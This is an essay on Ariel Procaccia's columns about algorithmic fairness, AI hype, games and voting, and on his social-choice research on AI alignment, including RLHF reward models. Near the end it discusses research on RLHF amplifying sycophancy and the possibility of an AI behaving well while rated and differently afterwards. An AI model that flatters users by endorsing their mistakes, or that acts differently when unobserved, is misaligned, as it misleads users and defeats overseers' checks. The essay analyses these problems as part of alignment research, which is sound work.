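In both groups the tool catches 80 percent of the people who would reoffend, and 80 percent of its flags are correct. By those two definitions it is fair. But it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in group A who would not reoffend, or 20 percent, and only 4 of the 80 in group B, or 5 percent. If it wrongly flagged 20 percent in group B too, that would be 16 people, and only half of its flags in that group would be correct.

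Better programming cannot remove the conflict. If *p* is the share of a group that would reoffend, *t* the share of those people whom the tool catches and *v* the share of its flags that are correct, then the share of harmless people it flags must equal

*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*.

When *p* differs between two groups and a tool flags some people correctly and others by mistake, *t*, *v* and the rate of false alarms cannot all be the same for both groups. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon, where Procaccia also worked at the time, published this relation in 2017.

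The real dispute behind it began in 2016, when ProPublica journalists investigated a widely used tool for predicting reoffending. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the case helped bring algorithmic bias to public attention. ProPublica found that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants nearly twice as often as white ones. The company that made it replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups. Each side was using a reasonable definition of fairness, and choosing between them means deciding which mistakes matter more, a question for courts and legislators as much as for engineers. Procaccia, whose publications include *Paradoxes in Fair Machine Learning*, was well placed to see the difficulty.

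Bad data can make every definition of fairness unreliable. Courts usually know only who was arrested again, so if the police arrest people in group A more readily, the reoffending figures are biased. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Sharad Goel, then at Stanford, found that algorithms meeting popular definitions of fairness are often flawed, and argued for more care in defining and measuring what an algorithm predicts.

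Other critics thought the approach too narrow. In Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019), Rachel Thomas of the University of San Francisco said many people had understood the message about bias but were "not yet thinking about justice". A facial recognition system that works equally well on every face could still help a government track its opponents. Procaccia's column mentions repressive governments, but as a danger separate from bias.

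The column is weakest on what companies will do. Procaccia concedes that research on ethics would be futile, "barring massive regulation", if the technology giants had an interest in the status quo. He trusts them because they want to avoid bad publicity, their employees put pressure on them, and their AI experts share the values of the research community. But experts can keep their values when they change jobs and still lose control over what they publish. In December 2020, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru said Google had fired her, and Google said she had resigned. In 2026 Brad Carson, who chairs a political fund backed by Anthropic, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers had forbidden them to publish.

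### What counts as AI

In *Beware of Geeks Bearing AI Gifts*, Procaccia (2019) separates the complaint that companies market AI dishonestly from the complaint that "AI" is a vague term. His example is Dynamic Yield, a start-up known for its AI, which McDonald's bought for $300 million in March 2019, hoping to personalise what it offered customers. Three months later Mike Mallazzo, the start-up's former head of content, wrote that its platform had nothing to do with AI. Dishonest marketing is common with any fashionable technology. Procaccia agrees that the term is vague but does not find this scandalous, because the field has covered many different things since it began.

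His example is A*, a method for finding routes that grew out of work on a robot in the 1960s. For each place it could go next, the program adds the distance to get there to an estimate of the distance remaining, and it explores the place with the lowest total first. The method can also solve puzzles, with positions of the puzzle in place of locations. Researchers consider A* one of the most important tools in AI, yet at each step it only adds two numbers, though he concedes in a footnote that the estimate can be arbitrarily complex.

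Procaccia advises investors and journalists to ask any company that calls itself "AI-powered" how its technology fits into the field. The advice is sensible, but the question is too easy to answer if A* counts as AI, as it does in his own example. By that standard, a great deal of ordinary software also counts, and a start-up could honestly pass the test with a product that does very little. It would be more useful to ask what the product does better than a simpler one, and how the company knows. Regulators have since acted on false claims about AI. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for overstating their use of it.

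The column's account of what AI could do is out of date. The scientists who founded the field at Dartmouth College in 1956 wanted machines that would use language, form abstractions, solve problems reserved for humans and improve themselves. Procaccia wrote that "we're still far from realizing that vision". By 2026 AI systems use language fluently and solve problems that used to need human experts. This progress doesn't affect his warning about labels, since a company can sell a poor product under the name of a technology that works.

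### From games to real opponents

By March 2020 AI had beaten the best human players of chess, Go and poker, and a program called AlphaStar had taken on professionals at the video game StarCraft II. Science News' *AI can learn real-world skills from playing StarCraft and Minecraft* describes such games as good places to practise exploring and adapting. *It's Time for AI to Outgrow Gaming*, in The Washington Post, argues for applying AI's success at games to "real-world strategic interactions", as Procaccia (2020) put it in *Op-ed about AI and games in the Washington Post*.

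Security patrols show how that can work. Suppose one guard protects two buildings, and a thief would gain 3 from the first or 1 from the second if it is unguarded. A guard who always watches the first building loses 1, because the thief goes to the other. If the guard chooses at random each day and watches the first building three days in four on average, the thief can expect only 3/4 from either, even after studying the guard's habits for months. Procaccia had worked on this kind of problem, and his publications include a 2017 chapter, *Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games*. Los Angeles airport began using software based on the idea to schedule checkpoints in 2007, well before the column.

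Most real conflicts are harder than two-player games like Go, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In such games, each player has a strategy that guarantees a certain result however the opponent plays. No such guarantee exists in general when there are several players or when their interests partly overlap. A program can also practise Go against itself millions of times under rules it knows exactly, but nobody can write down the rules of a trade negotiation or what each government wants from it.

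Progress since 2020 has been uneven, as those difficulties would suggest. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played the board game Diplomacy at a high level, negotiating with people in plain English, but this was still a game. DeepMind adapted its game-playing methods to compress video and find faster algorithms, which are practical problems without an opponent. The clearest case of a real strategic contest is military. An AI pilot beat a human F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulated dogfight in August 2020, and in 2023 a jet flown by AI practised against a crewed F-16 in the air. Procaccia had named autonomous weapons as a major concern a year before the gaming column.

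The last of these articles is about social media and voting. Procaccia (2020), in *Op-ed about social media in the Washington Post*, remarks that the article's "excruciatingly long headline says it all": *Social Media May Have Contributed to Record Voter Turnout in the 2020 Election*. The best-known experiment on this question covered 61 million Facebook users on the day of the 2010 congressional elections. Robert Bond, James Fowler and colleagues found that people who saw a reminder with pictures of friends who had voted were about 0.4 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw no reminder. They estimated that the reminder produced 340,000 extra votes, most of them from friends of the people who saw it. A repeat in 2012 also found an increase. But about 22 million more people voted in 2020 than in 2016, and 340,000 votes would be less than 2 percent of that rise. In a later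 experiment, researchers paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election, and found that this reduced political participation mainly online. The headline's "may have contributed" is fair if the contribution is understood to be small.

### Which dangers the columns name

Procaccia gives his fullest list of AI's dangers in the bias column: bias, autonomous weapons, job losses, help for repressive regimes and a superintelligent system that "doesn't have humanity's best interests at heart". He calls the last of these a well-loved science fiction theme that is "becoming a credible possibility", a fairly bold claim for a Bloomberg column in 2019. He then jokes about it in a footnote on the Terminator's accent, and the column on hype has another about people being turned into paper clips. Neither column mentions AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological weapons, or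 AI systems that deceive their testers. Nor does either discuss companies cutting corners on safety to stay ahead of rivals, although the column on hiring professors uses the same kind of reasoning about competition.

The bias column leaves these dangers to the AI community, which Procaccia believes is "equal to the task". How well that community can act as a check on companies depends partly on having members who do not work for them. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that as the labs draw professors and students away, society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build. Researchers can also become less independent before they leave. Stephen Casper, a Harvard professor who has vowed never to work for a big technology company, told Tiku that most people on his old floor at MIT had some idea of working for Anthropic one day, and that the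 prospect alone can narrow what researchers choose to study.

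## How the articles relate to research on AI alignment

In 2019 Procaccia left it to the AI community to address the danger of a superintelligent system that doesn't share humanity's interests. He has since worked on part of that problem himself. AI alignment means making AI systems act as people intend and in line with human values, and his research starts from the fact that people's values differ. A company that trains an AI on many people's judgments has to combine them, and its method works as a voting rule even if nobody chose it as one. Procaccia and his co-authors conclude that developers should choose the rule openly and test it as theorists test voting rules. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey he wrote with Halpern, Micha and three others, is the main statement of this view.

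None of the twenty articles has alignment in its title, and the 2019 remark about superintelligence, in the column on bias, comes closest to the subject. Alignment also does not come up in Harvard SEAS's *Can AI strengthen democracy and improve collective decision-making?*, a late 2025 interview in which Procaccia discusses citizens' assemblies and splitting rent. He says there that the challenge in all his work is to "define fairness precisely, then build algorithms that bring that definition to life". The alignment papers take the same approach, but this link, like most links between the papers and the articles, is an inference.

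### Ratings as votes

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers. Then they train the AI to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns scores into predicted choices. If two answers have scores *r* and *s*, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + *e*^−(*r* − *s*)). Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of one point gives 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

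Suppose 100 people compare three answers. Sixty rank them A, B, C and the other forty rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to B and to C, so A is the Condorcet winner. But if everyone judges every pair, A wins 120 comparisons, B wins 140 and C wins 40. The best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C.

| Pair | Actual votes | Votes the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60–40 | 42–58 |
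| A against C | 60–40 | 78–22 |
| B against C | 100–0 | 82–18 |

The model predicts the wrong winner for the first contest. It has only one score per answer, so it cannot match all three results. The best fit instead matches each answer's total number of wins. B's predicted wins, for example, are 58 + 82 = 140. Halpern and colleagues give a general theorem that, with unlimited data and a free choice of score for every answer, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their average share of wins, which is the voting rule known as the Borda count.

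The last step of RLHF can turn a small lead in score into a large lead in probability. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's score and *β* is how strongly the developers make training favor high scores. If the three answers start out equally likely, B's share rises to 51 percent when *β* is 1 and to 95 percent when *β* is 10.

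B could be the right choice, since everyone ranks it first or second, while forty people rank A last. But the developers may never have decided to favour compromise, and a technical detail can reverse the result. Many developers treat the minority's votes as noise and keep only the majority's preference for each pair before fitting the scores. On these ballots, that puts A first.

C also affects the outcome, even though it cannot win. Without it, A would have beaten B by 60 to 40. C might be B with a clumsier last sentence, and language models produce many such variants. Procaccia and two colleagues showed that adding near-duplicates can also change the scores of other answers, and proposed giving less weight to answers with many close neighbours. Their guarantee requires a measure of closeness and assumes that people's preferences change gradually as answers do, so it would not cover a clumsy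 sentence that all 100 people notice.

### Axioms that standard training fails

Voting theorists judge rules by axioms, properties that a fair rule should have. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024), which Procaccia co-wrote, applied two of them to reward models. Pareto optimality, the first of Arrow's two conditions, requires the result to respect any unanimous preference. Under pairwise majority consistency, if the majority's choices on all the pairs form a ranking that the reward model can express, the result must be that ranking. The example above breaks pairwise majority consistency, since the majority's ranking is A, B, C. Standard training satisfies Pareto optimality when every answer can have any score.

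Real reward models don't have that freedom, because they must also score answers that nobody has rated. Ge and colleagues assume a linear model, which describes each answer by a fixed list of features and scores it by multiplying each feature by a learned weight and adding the results. They prove that Bradley-Terry training can then fail both axioms, even with every voter's complete ranking. The same is true of any method that minimises a similar penalty for disagreeing with voters.

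A simplified version of their counterexample uses two features, say detail and warmth. Three answers score 2, 1 and 0 for detail and 1, 1 and 0 for warmth. Sixty of the 100 voters like both features but care more about warmth. The other 40 want as little detail as possible and don't care about warmth. Each answer also has a near-copy with slightly less detail, and the third answer's copy is also warmer by the same amount. All 100 voters prefer this copy to the third answer, 60 because it is warmer and 40 because it is less detailed.

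The reward model nevertheless scores the twin lower. Sixty voters prefer the first answer to the second and the second to the third, and evenly spaced scores fit those votes best. The model produces that spacing by giving weight to detail and almost none to warmth. To rank the twin correctly, it would have to change weights that all the other comparisons depend on, which would make its overall fit worse.

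Ge and colleagues offer a different rule, called "leximax Copeland subject to PO". It counts how many rivals each answer beats by a majority. Among the answers that a linear model can rank first without contradicting a unanimous preference, it ranks the one with the highest count first. It fills each lower place in the same way. The rule satisfies both axioms. It also guarantees that an answer most voters rank first comes first, and that a winner never loses by gaining support, which instant-runoff voting does not guarantee.

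The practical importance of this is unclear. The results are theoretical, and Ge and colleagues did not set out to outperform existing methods. Halpern and colleagues call the linear model a convenient special case, although they report that two other researchers have extended the failure to richer models. They concede that perfect unanimity is unlikely, but they study it because it is the clearest signal voters can send, and a method that can overrule everybody ignores it.

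### A vote on whom a car should hit

Procaccia had applied voting theory to machine decisions well before this work on chatbots. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017), which he co-wrote and which was published at a conference in 2018, considers a self-driving car whose brakes fail. The car can hit a wall and kill its passengers, or swerve and kill someone crossing the road. Philosophers have not agreed on principles for such a case, so the paper proposes asking the public.

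The system collects people's choices between pairs of outcomes, learns a model of each person's preferences, merges these models into one model of society, and holds a simulated vote when a dilemma arises. The data came from Moral Machine, a website where 1.3 million people had made 18 million such choices, about 14 each. The vote is a last resort for cases that neither engineering nor the law has settled.

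The paper also contains a theorem that seems at odds with the later research. If the merged model is a standard type in which each outcome has one underlying value and individual preferences vary randomly around it, all the common voting rules accept the same winner. The choice of rule then hardly matters, but only because the merging step has already settled the disagreement. In the example with 100 people, a merged model with the fitted scores would predict that B beats both rivals. Every common rule would choose B from that model, including rules that would have chosen A from the original ballots.

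### Error or disagreement

The Wired article follows Condorcet in treating votes as noisy estimates of what is best. Standard reward modelling treats ratings the same way. Ge and colleagues say that this does not suit alignment, where people can have "legitimate differences of opinion rooted in different values or priorities".

This is the main tension between Procaccia's articles and his alignment research. He does not appear to have changed his mind, since RoboVote already treated facts and preferences differently in 2016. By inference, Ge and colleagues' point about chatbots also counts against using Condorcet's theory for presidential elections.

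Prompts, like elections, mix questions that have a correct answer, such as whether a mushroom is poisonous, with questions that may not, such as how bluntly to criticise a friend's novel. Developers often can't distinguish error from disagreement using the usual data. If each person makes only one comparison and the result is 50–50, everyone may be indifferent, or two halves of the population may have strong, opposite preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons from each person are enough to distinguish these cases. Developers could make this change at little cost.

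Nash learning from human feedback is one of several ways developers can handle real disagreement. Instead of scoring answers, it chooses a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in direct comparisons. In the example, it would give A every time, but if majorities preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, it would vary its answer. When people choose with Bradley-Terry noise, no method that uses only anonymous comparisons has a better worst case for total satisfaction. When choices are nearly noiseless, the worst-case ratio of the best possible total satisfaction to the total achieved is at least twice as high for standard training as for Nash learning.

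Another approach, from a 2025 paper by Procaccia and three colleagues, is to train several reward models that together reproduce the split in the votes. An AI that picked one of them at random for each reply would give A about 60 percent of the time and B about 40 percent. The votes don't determine whether that is fairer than always giving the compromise or always following the majority.

### Flattery and Goodhart's law

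Better ways of counting raters' votes do not help when the raters reward the wrong thing. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study why language models often agree more readily with users' mistakes after RLHF. They trace the problem to the raters, some of whom may choose the answer that feels supportive, while others may share the user's mistake. The reward model then learns to score agreement above correction, and training makes the high-scoring answers more common. If the original model almost never endorses a particular mistake, training has little to amplify. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but they have not tested this.

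They tested publicly available reward models. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions and, for each prompt, generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the endorsements had the higher average score. They then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, agreement with the mistake became more common on the prompts where endorsements had scored higher on average and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

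The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues prove that the right penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the model's behaviour as little as possible. They have not tested this penalty, though earlier researchers reduced sycophancy with a similar one. The remedy requires a program that can recognise when an answer agrees with the user, which is hard when the user only hints at an opinion. Training may exploit that program's errors as well.

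The sycophancy paper came out in the same month as Procaccia's New York Times article on Goodhart's law, *Don't Trust the Rankings That Put China's Universities on Top*. Under Goodhart's law, a count of published papers may be a fair guide to a university's research until universities start trying to raise that count. Procaccia's note on the article does not mention AI, so applying the law to reward models is an inference, but a close one, because a reward model measures what people like and RLHF trains a model to score well on that measure.

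The mathematics in the sycophancy paper shows how such a measure can fail. Suppose a model endorses a user's mistake half the time. The reward model gives every correction 1 point and almost every endorsement 0, but one endorsement in a hundred is charming enough to get 5. On average, corrections score far higher. Light training, with *β* at 0.5, reduces endorsements from 50 to 40 percent. But at a *β* of 2, the rare charming endorsements become common, and the figure rises to 97 percent. The score is a good guide to typical answers, but not to the rare ones that heavier training favors. This can happen without anyone intending it, whereas universities may chase a ranking knowingly.

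### Preferences as a target

The sycophancy results support the broader objection that people's preferences may be the wrong target for alignment. If 60 of 100 raters like a flattering falsehood best, a rule that follows the majority will select it. Shapira and colleagues say their analysis supports replacing some human ratings with explicit rules or supervision by other models.

Some developers write a "constitution", a list of principles that guides the training, but Halpern and colleagues reply that people disagree about the principles too, and about which should prevail when two conflict, so those views still have to be combined. This shows that aggregation is hard to avoid, but not that quick choices between two answers are the best thing to aggregate. A rater who would pick the flattering answer might still vote for a rule against flattery.

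Voting theory also assumes that someone has already decided who votes. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel observes that social choice methods seem unable to settle whose views count, how to measure them or how to combine them. Axioms can at least rule out bad ways of combining them. Procaccia's articles may offer more on who votes than his alignment papers do, because a citizens' assembly is a worked-out method of choosing a small group to represent a large one. One can infer from the articles that a developer could recruit raters this way, or ask an assembly to write the principles. Either would fit Gabriel's point that democratic processes can give decisions about alignment a legitimacy that good arguments alone do not.

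### From a fair score to an obedient system

A second objection, which Halpern and colleagues acknowledge, is that the good properties of a reward model, such as fairness, need not carry over to the AI trained on it. Training that pushes hard for high scores can make the AI favor a few top-scoring answers even when the scores support a wide range, so minority views may disappear from the output even though the reward model accounted for them.

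Their reply is to apply the theory to the system's behaviour as well as to its scores. Nash learning does this because it compares whole patterns of answers, and its guarantee about satisfaction holds even with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. This addresses distortions that training introduces predictably, but not a system that behaves well while people are rating it and differently afterwards, because a voting rule can only count judgments of behaviour that the raters have seen.
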